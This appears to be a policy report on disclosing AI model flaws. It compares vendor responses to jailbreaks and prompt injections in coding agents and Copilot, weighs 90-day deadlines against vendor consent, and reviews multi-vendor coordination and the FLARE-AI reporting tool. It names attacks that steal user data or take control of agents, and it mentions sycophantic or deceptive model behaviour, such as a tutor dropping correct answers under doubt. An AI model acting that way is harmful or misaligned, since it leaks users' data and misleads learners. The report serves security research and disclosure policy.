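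*Talking Trojan* (Boucher and Anderson, 2022) used the program-code flaw to compare how companies and non-profits responded, and to examine whether it mattered if a company handled reports itself or outsourced them. According to Piao and colleagues, the language-system suppliers responded little, and most had released no fix at the time. Four suppliers are too few to show that AI vendors are worse than others, but the researchers had told them all about the same problem.

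On 21 August 2025, the security firm VerSprite emailed the makers of CodeGPT, a coding assistant, to report a flaw that could send a user's data to an attacker without the user noticing. It also contacted several administrators of the product's Discord channel directly. Nobody acknowledged the report. The flaw was still present in a version released on 27 August, and VerSprite's *Another Day, Another Leak* reports no fix at the time of publication. VerSprite says vendors of comparable tools had promptly fixed related flaws, which suggests that this one was fixable.

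Barton-Cooper reported a jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025 and got only an automated reply. Ten months later, he and Gleave named the company in an article but didn't reveal the jailbreak method. They mention neither a fix nor any later contact.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave often had to approach people they knew at AI companies before anyone paid attention to a finding. Developers do listen to Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, but they still dispute how serious a finding is and decide for themselves whether and when to update their safeguards.

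### Consent in research papers

Researchers who publish in academic journals and at conferences often describe how they handled disclosure. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), which gives advice on research into the security of language technology, recommends contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and recording this in the paper. It doesn't require the vendor's permission to publish. It advises researchers who can't complete coordinated disclosure to try to tell others who are affected, decide whether publication is still appropriate and explain their reasoning.

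*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) examined weaknesses in systems built on language models. According to its disclosure statement, the affected providers received prompts, the models' responses and descriptions of what went wrong through their designated channels for model or safety feedback. The public version leaves out the riskiest details. Full transcripts went only to the providers and, in confidence, to peer reviewers. The statement doesn't mention any provider's consent.

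The March 2026 paper *ADVERSA* tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and was published without advance notice to the companies. The paper's stated reason is that its successful jailbreaks used general approaches that other researchers had already described, so there was no new technical flaw to report. It omits the exact prompts because they could help attackers.

These two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the prompts would help an attacker, they would probably also help the vendors test their safeguards. A stronger justification would have been that Google doesn't accept jailbreak reports through its disclosure program. Even so, a short email to each company would have taken little effort and wouldn't have required anyone's consent.

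None of these papers reports written consent to publish. Carlini and colleagues come closest. They had OpenAI's approval for the experiment and agreed to withhold some figures, but they don't say whether the approval was in writing. Other authors may have obtained consent without mentioning it. Researchers who want to show that they had permission should state who gave it and whether it covered the testing, the publication or both.

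### How quickly vendors responded

The table compares the cases with the best records. "Not mentioned" means that the published accounts don't discuss consent.

| Flaw | Reported | Vendor's reply | Fix | Published | Consent to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying part of OpenAI's models | Before March 2024 | Approved the experiment and checked results | Defenses added before publication | March 2024 | Not mentioned; some figures withheld at OpenAI's request |
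| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | Worked on a fix | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Not mentioned; Aim waited for the fix |
| ChatGPT's training data | 30 August 2023 | Discussed the details | Published method blocked; date unknown | 28 November 2023 | Not mentioned; 90-day deadline |
| Control of Devin | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledgment only | None known at publication | 6 August 2025 | No answer about coordinating disclosure |
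| Data theft through Windsurf | 30 May 2025 | Acknowledgment, then silence | None at publication | Around 21 August 2025 | None given |
| Data theft through CodeGPT | 21 August 2025 | None | None at publication | After 27 August 2025 | None given |
| Invisible characters in language systems | By 2022 | Little response | None from most suppliers at the time | By 2022 | Not mentioned |
| SpaceXAI jailbreak | October 2025 | Automated reply | None known | August 2026, without the method | Not mentioned |
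| Jailbreaks in *ADVERSA* | Not reported | Does not apply | Does not apply | March 2026 | Not sought |

Vendors responded at different speeds to the same kind of flaw. EchoLeak and the flaws in Devin, Windsurf and CodeGPT were all prompt injections that affected an application. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, while the other three vendors had released no known fix when the researchers published. Some vendors in Rehberger's series fixed comparable problems within days.

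Differences between the companies probably matter more. Microsoft has a team that investigates every vulnerability report, but Aim still had to wait for the right people to get involved. Windsurf was losing its leaders. A small company may have nobody whose job is to read reports, even if it publishes an email address for them.

An acknowledgment did not reliably predict what the vendor would do next. Cognition and Windsurf both acknowledged reports within days and then stopped responding. A researcher would learn more by asking for a named contact and a date for the next update, and could treat a missed date as a reason to involve a coordinator.

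### What publication changed

The Windsurf case is the best evidence that publication gets a vendor's attention. The company ignored Rehberger's questions for almost three months, then contacted him after his post appeared. But it only promised to work on fixes, and Tenable had also been writing to the company. Publication may have prompted the reply without speeding up the repair.

Microsoft fixed the flaw before it was published, so publication can't have caused the fix. The prospect of publication may have helped, since Microsoft knew that Aim was a security company with a discovery to announce. OpenAI similarly knew the date the training-data paper would appear. Neither case shows how quickly the vendor would have acted if the researchers had promised to stay silent.

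Publication also helped customers. After Rehberger's posts, customers of Devin and Windsurf could restrict the agents' access or stop using them. He advised Windsurf's customers to ask their account managers about the flaws. Customers can't take these steps if they don't know about a flaw, and a vendor that isn't working on a fix gives them no other protection.

The main argument against publishing is that attackers will use the information. These accounts include no reports of an attack that followed publication, but that is weak evidence that publishing is safe, because researchers usually can't see attacks on other people's systems and a victim may never learn how the data got out. Rehberger evidently took the danger seriously, since he withheld the prompts for the unfixed Windsurf flaws.

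Several of the flaws had more than one discoverer. A second team found the flaw in OpenAI's models, other people noticed ChatGPT's odd behavior, Tenable also reported the Windsurf flaw, and a researcher named Elad Beber independently reported one of the Anthropic flaws in Rehberger's series. All of them were researchers or curious users, not known attackers, and popular products attract several people looking for the same things. But if honest people keep finding the same flaws within weeks of each other, a vendor shouldn't assume that criminals can't find them too.

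The most drastic response to a jailbreak came from the US government, which restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic later introduced an open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. The episode probably affected Anthropic's reporting rules more than any blog post discussed here affected a vendor's, but most researchers can't expect that kind of attention from a government.

### The cases that never became public

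These cases can't show how often AI vendors fix flaws or how long they usually take, because there are only a few cases and most of the information comes from the researchers. Microsoft commented on EchoLeak, but Cognition has not published an explanation of why it stopped answering Rehberger. The researchers also chose which cases to write about, and may have favored serious reports that vendors ignored over minor flaws that were fixed quickly.

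Other findings reach the public without any record of disclosure to the vendor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks simply post them on X. Those posts may show that a jailbreak worked, but they don't show how the vendor would have handled a private report.

Some researchers hold back even when no vendor has told them to. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, an April message to a security mailing list, Dahlman (2026) described struggling with whether it was ethical to release a demonstration of flaws that were already public.

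Contracts probably cause the largest gap in the public record. Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties can't describe their findings without the company's consent, and most of the reports 0DIN has bought are still hidden. The public cases therefore come mostly from people who had no contract with the vendor or whose vendor cooperated. If a vendor refuses consent and the researcher obeys, the public may never learn about the flaw or the request to publish it.

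## Do deadlines work better than vendor consent, and do they suit AI models?

The published AI cases are too few to show whether deadlines work better than vendor consent. The longer record for ordinary software favors deadlines, because vendors seem to patch faster when a flaw is public or soon will be. Deadlines suit AI models less well because a vendor may never fully fix a jailbreak, and anyone who reads a published one can use it. These are good reasons to keep the prompt private but weak reasons to hide that a safeguard failed.

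### What an economic model predicts

Vendors have less reason to patch quickly than their customers would like, because customers bear much of the loss from an attack. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) built an economic model in which a vendor chooses when to release a patch and a planner acting for the public, much like CERT/CC, chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. In the model, the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society. The planner can get the vendor to patch sooner by shortening the secrecy period, and sometimes the vendor then releases the patch on the day the flaw is made public.

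When Arora and colleagues let the vendor in their model choose the patch's quality, a longer secret period didn't always lead to a better patch. This weakens an objection vendors might raise, that short deadlines produce bad patches. If some users have a workaround, such as switching off the faulty feature, the planner in the model can publish sooner, although this sometimes raises the total cost because other users can't protect themselves.

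The model supports having a deadline, but not 90 days in particular. The best length depends on how much damage attackers do before and after publication, which is hard to measure.

### Do vendors patch faster?

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate that publishing a vulnerability made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of patching on any given day, the average wait would be 100 days. At 2.5%, it would be 40 days.

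That is a large effect, but it comes from observed cases rather than an experiment, and the flaws that became public early may have differed from the rest. It also reflects what vendors do once a flaw is public, whereas a deadline should ideally get them to act before then.

Project Zero's records are better evidence about deadlines. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws in its count before it published them. Project Zero also saw one vendor respond 40% faster over seven years and another double the frequency of its security updates. Earlier, when its researchers let vendors choose the publication date, many fixes took more than six months.

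The table shows how long vendors took to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in different years. The first three rows come from Schoen (2022), and the last two are averages calculated from Google Project Zero's public trackers, *Reporting Transparency 2025* and *Reporting Transparency*.

| Reported in | Fixed reports | Average time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 199 | 67 days |
| 2020 | 87 | 54 days |
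| 2021 | 63 | 52 days |
| June–December 2025 | 37 | 81 days |
| 2026, to 3 November | 57 | 48 days |

Vendors got faster between 2019 and 2021, but the trend doesn't continue in the later figures. About a third of the 2025 fixes took more than 90 days. The 2026 average will probably rise, because it leaves out 44 reports that were still within their deadline and six that had passed it. The mix of products and the averages for different vendors also change from year to year. Between 2019 and 2021, the Linux developers took 25 days on average and Microsoft took 83.

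Deadlines don't work on every vendor. Five of the six overdue flaws on the 2026 tracker were in Android and Pixel phones, which are products of Google, Project Zero's parent company. The oldest two had gone 231 days without a fix.

Project Zero's results may also overstate what an ordinary researcher could achieve. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may act faster on its reports because they trust the team and know it will publish. Project Zero adds that some vendors prioritize its reports over reports without deadlines. Part of the gain may therefore come from delaying other researchers' reports, and that part would shrink if everyone set a deadline.

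### Does publication lead to attacks?

Ransbotham and Mitra (2016), in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, report that full disclosure leads to attacks, but that the attacks end sooner. A short burst of attacks could do more or less damage than a long series of quiet ones, so this finding doesn't settle which policy is safer. It also concerns full disclosure, in which the finder may not have given the vendor any time to fix the flaw.

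Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws makes little difference to attackers in the short term. Its reports usually describe one part of an attack, and turning that part into a reliable attack takes skill and money. An attacker with enough of both could probably find another way in. The team has seen no substantial difference in opportunistic attacks between flaws published at the deadline and flaws published after a patch, but it gives no figures for this and has an interest in defending its policy.

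Secrecy also protects users less than it once did. ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* cites figures from the security firm Mandiant on the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first known attack. That time fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to five days in 2023, and in 2025 the first known attack came about seven days before disclosure on average. These figures cover only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never attacked, but they weaken the assumption that users are safe while a flaw stays secret.

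### An illustrative comparison

A calculation with invented numbers shows when a deadline reduces harm. Suppose a flaw does 1 unit of harm a day while it is secret and 10 a day once it is public, and the harm stops when the vendor releases a fix. Suppose also that under a consent rule, the vendor takes 200 days to release the fix and nobody publishes before then.

| Rule | Fix arrives | Harm while secret | Harm while public | Total |
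|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor consent | Day 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 90-day deadline | Day 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 90-day deadline | Day 120 | 90 | 300 | 390 |

If the vendor misses the deadline, the total harm is 90 plus 10 for each day after day 90 until the fix. It reaches the consent rule's total of 200 on day 101, so the deadline does less harm only if the fix comes before then.

A deadline can cause more harm than the consent rule on one flaw and still cause less overall, because the policy applies to many flaws. Suppose vendors fix 95% of them on day 60 and the other 5% on day 120. Even with a harm of 390 for each late fix, the average would be 76.5 per flaw, far below the 200 under the consent rule. The consent rule would cause less harm only if more than about 42% of the fixes were late.

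The result depends heavily on how vendors would behave without a deadline. If they fixed every flaw on day 70 anyway, the consent rule's total would be 70, slightly lower than the deadline's. Project Zero's earlier experience suggests that many would take much longer, but a vendor with a good record could reasonably argue that a deadline adds risk without any benefit.

The comparison leaves out several factors. Harm continues after a patch appears, because many users install it late and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Publication lets some users protect themselves, which could bring the harm below 10 a day. A rushed patch may fail. The harm from a secret flaw can grow, because every extra day gives someone else a chance to find it.

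### When several people find the same flaw

AI tools have made that last problem much worse. If two people run similar tools on the same code, they may well find the same flaw. The second person might be another researcher, who sends the vendor a duplicate report, or an attacker, who exploits the flaw while everyone else observes the embargo.

Open-source maintainers already see duplicate reports. Bagnall (2026) estimates in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws in Samba, software that lets different operating systems share files, are reported more than once. His message was part of a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, where Clemens Lang of Red Hat had written that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws within the embargo period.

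Some maintainers have concluded that embargoes on these flaws are pointless. Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find anything a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in secret. In the same discussion, Coopersmith (2026) wrote that the developers of the Linux kernel and three widely used DNS servers, which look up internet addresses, seemed to agree. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, considers any flaw reported with AI to be public by definition.

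Jacob Bachmeyer argued in the thread that working in secret under an embargo can delay the patch, which is hard to justify if attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. He was answering ROI AI (2026), a company account that called it careless to publish reports because this enables attackers and pressures maintainers.

Bagnall makes a better argument for secrecy, which is that language models also help attackers turn a patch into a working attack, so it matters more that everyone who ships the affected software releases the patch at the same time. Torvalds described how little time defenders now have, telling a conference that someone had blogged about the implications of one kernel fix within three hours, according to *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia*.

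A short embargo is compatible with both concerns. Linux distributions, which package the kernel and other programs for users, share advance reports on a private list. Openwall, which hosts the list, recorded 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026. The embargoes lasted 8.6 days on average, and half lasted less than a week. A week is enough to prepare a joint release, and it gives other people much less time to find the flaw than 90 days would.

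Rediscovery strengthens the case for a deadline in the illustrative comparison. If it raises the harm from a secret flaw from 1 unit a day to 3, the consent rule leads to 600 units of harm over 200 days. A 90-day deadline then leads to less harm if the fix arrives before day 123, rather than day 101. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws easily. In that model, disclosure means a vendor revealing a flaw by releasing an update, so the result bears only indirectly on researchers' deadlines, but AI is clearly making the search easier.

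A consent rule works poorly when another researcher finds the same flaw, because it binds only the people who accepted it. The vendor can stop the first researcher from publishing for a year, but a second researcher who never joined the program can still publish the flaw during that time.

### How fixing a model differs from patching software

A company that runs its model on its own servers can often respond faster than a software vendor, because it can add a filter or change the model's instructions within hours, and the change reaches every user at once. In Schoen's figures for three web browsers, fixes took 46 days on average to reach users, but developers had published the code after only nine. A hosted model avoids most of that 37-day release delay, which suggests that a 90-day deadline is too generous when a filter is enough. The vendor still has to test the filter, since one that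 blocks too much will refuse legitimate questions.

However, a filter may block only one version of a jailbreak. OpenAI blocked the published method for extracting ChatGPT's training data, and researchers later described another. Similarly, Willison (2026) quotes researchers who expect that defending against prompt injection will remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models can identify the source of each instruction. Google thinks lasting fixes take long-term work across several disciplines, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this.

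Partial fixes change the illustrative comparison considerably. Suppose the vendor blocks half the attacks on day 60 and makes no further progress. If the jailbreak stayed secret, it would do 130 units of harm over 200 days. Publishing the method on day 90 would raise the total to 625, because the attacks that still worked would do 5 units a day instead of 0.5. Publication might push the vendor to find a better fix, but if none exists, it only helps attackers.

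It is also hard to say when a jailbreak counts as fixed. Suppose a jailbreak used to work on 20% of attempts and now works on 1%. An attacker who tries 300 times still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The vendor has made attacks slower and easier to detect but hasn't stopped them.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a similar result from the UK AI Security Institute's tests. As of December 2025, the institute's testers had broken the safeguards of every leading model they tried, but the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. A simple count of broken models would not show this progress.

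This uncertainty is an argument for a fixed publication date. If a researcher may publish only "after a fix", she and the vendor have to agree on whether an attack that still works 1% of the time counts as fixed, and the vendor can always say the fix isn't finished.

Once a company has released a downloadable model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, it can't recall the copies. It can publish a safer version, but anyone can keep the old one. A consent rule could therefore let the vendor delay publication forever while waiting for a fix that will never reach those copies, whereas with a deadline the researcher would publish a method that works on them permanently. But publication may add little to what attackers can already do, since Davies found such models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Businesses that run the model also need to know about the weakness, because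 they can add their own filters.

Some of what a jailbroken model produces stays dangerous after the vendor blocks the jailbreak. Instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, if correct, will still be correct then, so no embargo period makes them safe to publish. Software flaws rarely raise this problem, because the code that demonstrates a flaw usually stops working on any computer that has the patch.

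### The case for vendor control

Project Zero defends its deadlines mainly by arguing that attackers need skill and money to turn its reports into something usable. That argument fails for many jailbreaks, because anyone can copy the prompt into a chatbot. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and they agree that researchers shouldn't post powerful jailbreaks openly.

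The vendor can also search its records to see whether anyone is already using the method, and test whether a planned fix blocks related prompts. A researcher who set a publication date three months earlier can't take the results into account unless the vendor shares them.

When publication could do very great harm, a fixed deadline works better than a consent rule only if the fix arrives almost on time. If publication raised the harm to 1,000 units a day instead of 10, the fix would have to arrive within about three hours of the 90-day deadline. For a jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon, it is reasonable to let the vendor permanently block publication of the prompts and answers.

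### The case against it

The vendor is judging its own product. Companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies often rate reports against criteria that outsiders can't see. If the vendor also controls publication, nobody else can check the rating.

Secrecy also removes much of the pressure to fix the flaw. Customers keep using the product because they don't know about the flaw, and the vendor has no deadline to meet. Vendors never fixed some of the flaws that Google's researchers reported under this arrangement.

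Consent rules may not even keep jailbreaks private. Researchers who refuse to sign an NDA sometimes post their findings on X, where attackers can read them before the vendor does. A researcher who feels mistreated may do the same out of anger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this can happen when vendors make legal threats or break their promises, and cite an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft flaws.

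They propose narrower NDAs that would cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the vendor had fixed the jailbreak or a set period had passed. This answers most of the case for vendor control, which concerns publishing the method rather than the fact that a safeguard failed.

Even a general description might help attackers by telling them where to look. Project Zero has considered this objection to naming the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis explains that the early notice is meant to help companies whose products contain the affected code prepare for the patch. Project Zero thinks the notice doesn't materially help attackers, since all complex software has flaws. This argument is at least as strong for jailbreaks. Testers have broken every leading model they tried, so attackers gain very little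 from hearing that one more jailbreak exists.

### Transluce's middle course

Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, set different rules for different findings in the first version of its disclosure policy, dated 27 August 2026. It classes findings as security vulnerabilities if they are reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable and useful to attackers in the near term, and a specific fix is feasible. These criteria cover conventional security flaws and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and serious failures involving cyberattacks or biology.

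Transluce generally reports these to the developer first and, if the affected system is publicly available, generally publishes within 60 days of that report. The two can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Unlike 0DIN, which sets no date for model vulnerabilities, Transluce sets a rough limit that developers can't extend by doing nothing.

A developer could argue that a universal jailbreak doesn't meet the requirement for a feasible fix. But the developer would gain little by this, because the finding would then probably count as a behavioral flaw, for which Transluce doesn't promise any advance notice.

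Transluce decides case by case whether to publish behavioral flaws, such as sycophancy, manipulation, deception and hate speech, and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, Transluce could reasonably publish at once that the tutoring chatbot drops correct answers when a pupil doubts them. Attackers can't do much with that information, schools could use it to choose a better tutor, and retraining the model might take months.

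The policy lets Transluce withhold details that would do more harm than good, such as instructions for making weapons. It mentions open-weight models in particular because nobody can patch the copies already in use. Transluce can still give the developer more detail than it gives the public.

Transluce may also keep some of its attack prompts from the developer, which is a sensible way to detect partial fixes. Suppose it has 50 prompts that exploit the same weakness and shares 30. If the developer's fix stops those 30 but the other 20 still work, the developer has blocked the examples without repairing the weakness.

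Transluce may decline to give a developer advance notice if the developer lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to offer researchers legal protection, but their users could suffer if a serious flaw became public without warning.

The biggest gap in Transluce's policy is the exception for binding agreements. Transluce sometimes signs an NDA to get special access to a system, and the NDA may prevent it from following the policy. In that case, Transluce promises only to keep to the policy's spirit as far as the contract allows. A developer could therefore restore a consent rule by making confidentiality a condition of access. The developer has much less leverage over tests of a public product, which Transluce can run without special access.

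## How can a flaw shared by several vendors be disclosed?

Most disclosure terms are written for one researcher and one vendor, but a jailbreak often works on several companies' models. If the researcher has signed an NDA with one company, the NDA may bar her from warning the others. Even if that company lets her publish, the other companies' users may still be exposed.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) warned of two jailbreak methods that affected several generative AI services. CERT/CC published it with a statement from one of the vendors, China's DeepSeek, which promised to keep improving its model's protections.

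Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties may report a jailbreak to a second company. Since OpenAI's NDA covers "findings" as well as prompts, a cautious participant would tell nobody else. Anthropic does let people who send it software flaws or cyber jailbreaks report them to other affected companies.

Researchers also have a financial reason not to warn every affected company. Bounties usually reward new findings, and 0DIN buys only unreported ones, so a researcher who emails all the companies first may not be paid for the finding.

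### Three vendors and one jailbreak

Suppose a researcher discovers on 1 March that one jailbreak works on chatbots from three invented companies. Alder runs a paid bounty with an NDA and can block the jailbreak by 21 March. Birch has an ordinary disclosure program and needs until 15 May to block it. Cedar lists a security address but never replies or fixes anything.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in products from two vendors, Alder and Birch, and joins Alder's bounty program and reports the flaw only there. Alder's users are safe in three weeks, but Birch doesn't start work on a fix because nobody has told it about the flaw. Alder could give the researcher permission to warn Birch, but it has little reason to hurry, since its own product is fixed and the delay mostly hurts a competitor.

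If she tells all three companies on 1 March without signing anything, they still have to settle when the method becomes public.

| Who decides | Publication | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, once its own fix is ready | 21 March | Birch's users are exposed to a public method for 55 days, and Cedar's indefinitely |
| All three vendors, by consent | Never | Cedar's users stay exposed to anyone who finds the jailbreak, and get no warning |
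| The researcher, after 90 days | 30 May | Only Cedar's users are exposed to a public method |

Unanimous consent is harder to get when more vendors are involved. If each vendor had an 80% chance of agreeing within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree in that time would be about 51% for three vendors and about 21% for seven.

The 90-day deadline works best here, but publishing the full method would still leave Cedar's users worse off. The researcher could instead announce on 30 May that the jailbreak exists, that Alder and Birch have blocked it and that Cedar never answered, without including the prompt. Attackers would learn that Cedar's model is vulnerable but not how to exploit it, and Cedar's business customers could add a filter or change suppliers.

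### How software security handles several vendors

Software companies often use the same code, so coordinators have long dealt with shared flaws. If the researcher sent the jailbreak to CERT/CC on 1 March and CERT/CC took the case, it would contact all three companies and, by default, publish on 15 April, 45 days later. CERT/CC could give Birch another 30 days if Birch asked, but Cedar couldn't delay publication by staying silent. The researcher would need to contact CERT/CC before signing Alder's NDA, because the NDA would bar sharing the jailbreak with third parties, including CERT/CC.

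The main guidance for such cases is *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. FIRST developed the guidelines from work with a US government agency because the international standards on disclosure deal mainly with one researcher and one vendor. In FIRST's terms, Alder, Birch and Cedar are "peer" vendors because they make similar products independently.

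FIRST expects that researchers will sometimes tell only one of the affected vendors, often because they don't know who else is affected. It recommends that either the researcher or that vendor pass the report to a coordinator. If several coordinators are involved, they should choose one to lead.

Vendors don't always warn each other about shared flaws. Some don't know that a competitor has the same problem, and FIRST acknowledges that others may stay quiet for a competitive advantage. A flaw in how web servers pass requests to other programs, later named httpoxy, was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered many times, but nobody investigated how it affected similar products until 2016, when attackers were found using it. The investigation led to 14 CVE IDs. In another case, a program for looking up internet addresses gained a protection in 1999 that many similar programs still lacked in 2008.

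When many vendors are affected and secrecy is hard to maintain, FIRST suggests a limited early notice. It names the product, the worst possible impact and the place where the full advisory will appear, without hinting at how an attack works. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption project, used such a notice in 2016 to give its users five days' warning of several serious fixes. A similar notice might help with a vendor like Cedar, whose customers could press it for an answer.

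Some of FIRST's advice needs changing for AI models. Software vendors try to release patches together so that one vendor's patch doesn't reveal the flaw in another's product. But outsiders can't inspect a filter on Alder's servers, and an attacker would have to know the jailbreak already to notice that it had stopped working. So Alder can protect its users on 21 March without waiting for Birch, as long as it doesn't describe the jailbreak.

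FIRST also recommends using one CVE ID when several products contain the same unmodified code. Companies that train their own models don't share code in this sense, even if the same prompt works on all their models. A coordinator can still cover these companies in a single advisory, as CERT/CC did in April 2025.

### What CERT/CC's parent institute learned from AI cases

In November 2023, Carnegie Mellon University announced an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) at its Software Engineering Institute, which also runs CERT/CC. The team handles threats and vulnerabilities involving AI systems.

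Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, and her colleague Gregory Touhill presented the team's early lessons after a little over six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. They had concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and occur throughout a system, including the software around the model. They also considered existing cybersecurity processes mature. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change.

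Other researchers were much less confident. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security, argues that applying existing reporting methods to AI is "doomed to fail". It lists unsolved problems including protecting companies' rights in their data and models, getting the right organization to take ownership of a flaw, and deciding what information others need to learn from an incident.

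It is especially hard to settle who is responsible for a shared flaw. If a jailbreak works on a travel company's chatbot, the company may blame the developer of the underlying model, and the developer may blame the company's setup. A coordinator can send the report to both, but it can't make either of them accept responsibility.

AISIRT's experience suggests that existing processes can deliver a report to every vendor, but it is weaker evidence that they can establish when a jailbreak is fixed. Longpre and colleagues note in their FLARE-AI paper that models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. They add that companies can change a hosted model without users noticing, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce a flaw later. A coordinator working with five vendors may face five different standards for what counts as fixed.

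### What the FLARE-AI survey found

Researchers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several AI developers. They often had to send it to several places, each with its own form and expectations. The team therefore compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organizations and databases of AI incidents.

The shortest form, on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page, had seven fields, and the longest, run by MITRE, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organizations. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or planned to soon. Recipients said they needed this information to set priorities, since a jailbreak already on social media requires a faster response than one under embargo.

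The figure for coordination may overstate how much developers coordinate. Longpre and colleagues count a system if its operator has a coordinated disclosure policy and processes for sharing reports with others, such as governments or affected vendors. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

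The nine systems counted as providing for public disclosure include some that require the vendor's consent, because a system qualifies if its form or process includes any way to make a reported flaw public. Anthropic's HackerOne form for software flaws qualifies, although researchers who used it needed written notice from Anthropic before publishing. The survey rates individual forms, not companies, and it didn't rate Anthropic's biology bounty, which forbids participants to disclose even a fixed jailbreak without permission.

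OpenAI appears twice, once for its Bugcrowd form, which counts as allowing disclosure, and once for its form for reporting harmful content, which doesn't. Neither result shows what OpenAI's biology NDA permits.

The team examined the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and some results are already out of date. For example, Anthropic's HackerOne program has since closed. The survey is still useful for finding possible channels, but researchers need to read each channel's current terms before reporting.

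### Sending one report to many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a researcher could fill in one form for all the affected parties. Between June and August 2025, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, nine of them from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some security researchers tested early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had found.

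Researchers wanted a short form, while recipients of reports wanted details such as the model's version and whether the researcher had reached it through a website or another product. The final form has six required fields and up to 30 in total. Most of the organizations consulted were North American or European, so the form may suit vendors elsewhere less well, which could matter for a jailbreak that also affects a Chinese model.

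Besides answering questions about harm and misuse, the researcher states at the start of the form whether the flaw involves sexual images of children. If it does, the process stops and the form refers the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal.

Otherwise, she names the affected systems, describes the flaw and can add evidence and her plans for publication. FLARE-AI displays the policies that the flaw may violate. This helps with shared flaws because vendors forbid different things. A jailbreak that produces explicit fiction, for example, might break two companies' rules but not a third's.

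FLARE-AI then creates a report that both people and software can read, and suggests where to send it. The researcher can download the report and handle the disclosure herself, or she can choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, incident databases and coordinators, and the tool will send it to them through a direct connection or an official email address. She can leave out her name.

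In the earlier example, the researcher could notify Alder, Birch and Cedar on the same day with one form. The tool doesn't negotiate a common embargo, though, and it can't release her from an NDA or make Cedar reply. She should include CERT/CC among the recipients if she wants help with a common date or a silent vendor.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how a shared flaw can be disclosed through FLARE-AI, which the team released in July 2026. FLARE-AI connects to the platform CERT/CC uses to manage cases. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted. McIlvenny explained that someone who finds a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors' products have the same weakness. CERT/CC can check those products for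 them.

Neither the paper nor the university's announcement reports how many people have used FLARE-AI or how many flaws vendors have fixed as a result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave described FLARE-AI in August as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part. Several organizations have committed to receiving its reports, but that doesn't commit them to acting on them. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

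### Proposals for a central coordinator

FLARE-AI grew out of *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a broader 2025 plan by 34 authors. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* summarizes the plan's proposals for researchers, AI companies and a new coordinating body.

Researchers would submit standardized reports with enough detail for others to reproduce the flaw. For flaws in a model's answers, they would also state how often the bad answers appeared for relevant prompts. Companies would accept anonymous reports, pay for a wider range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the companies' rules.

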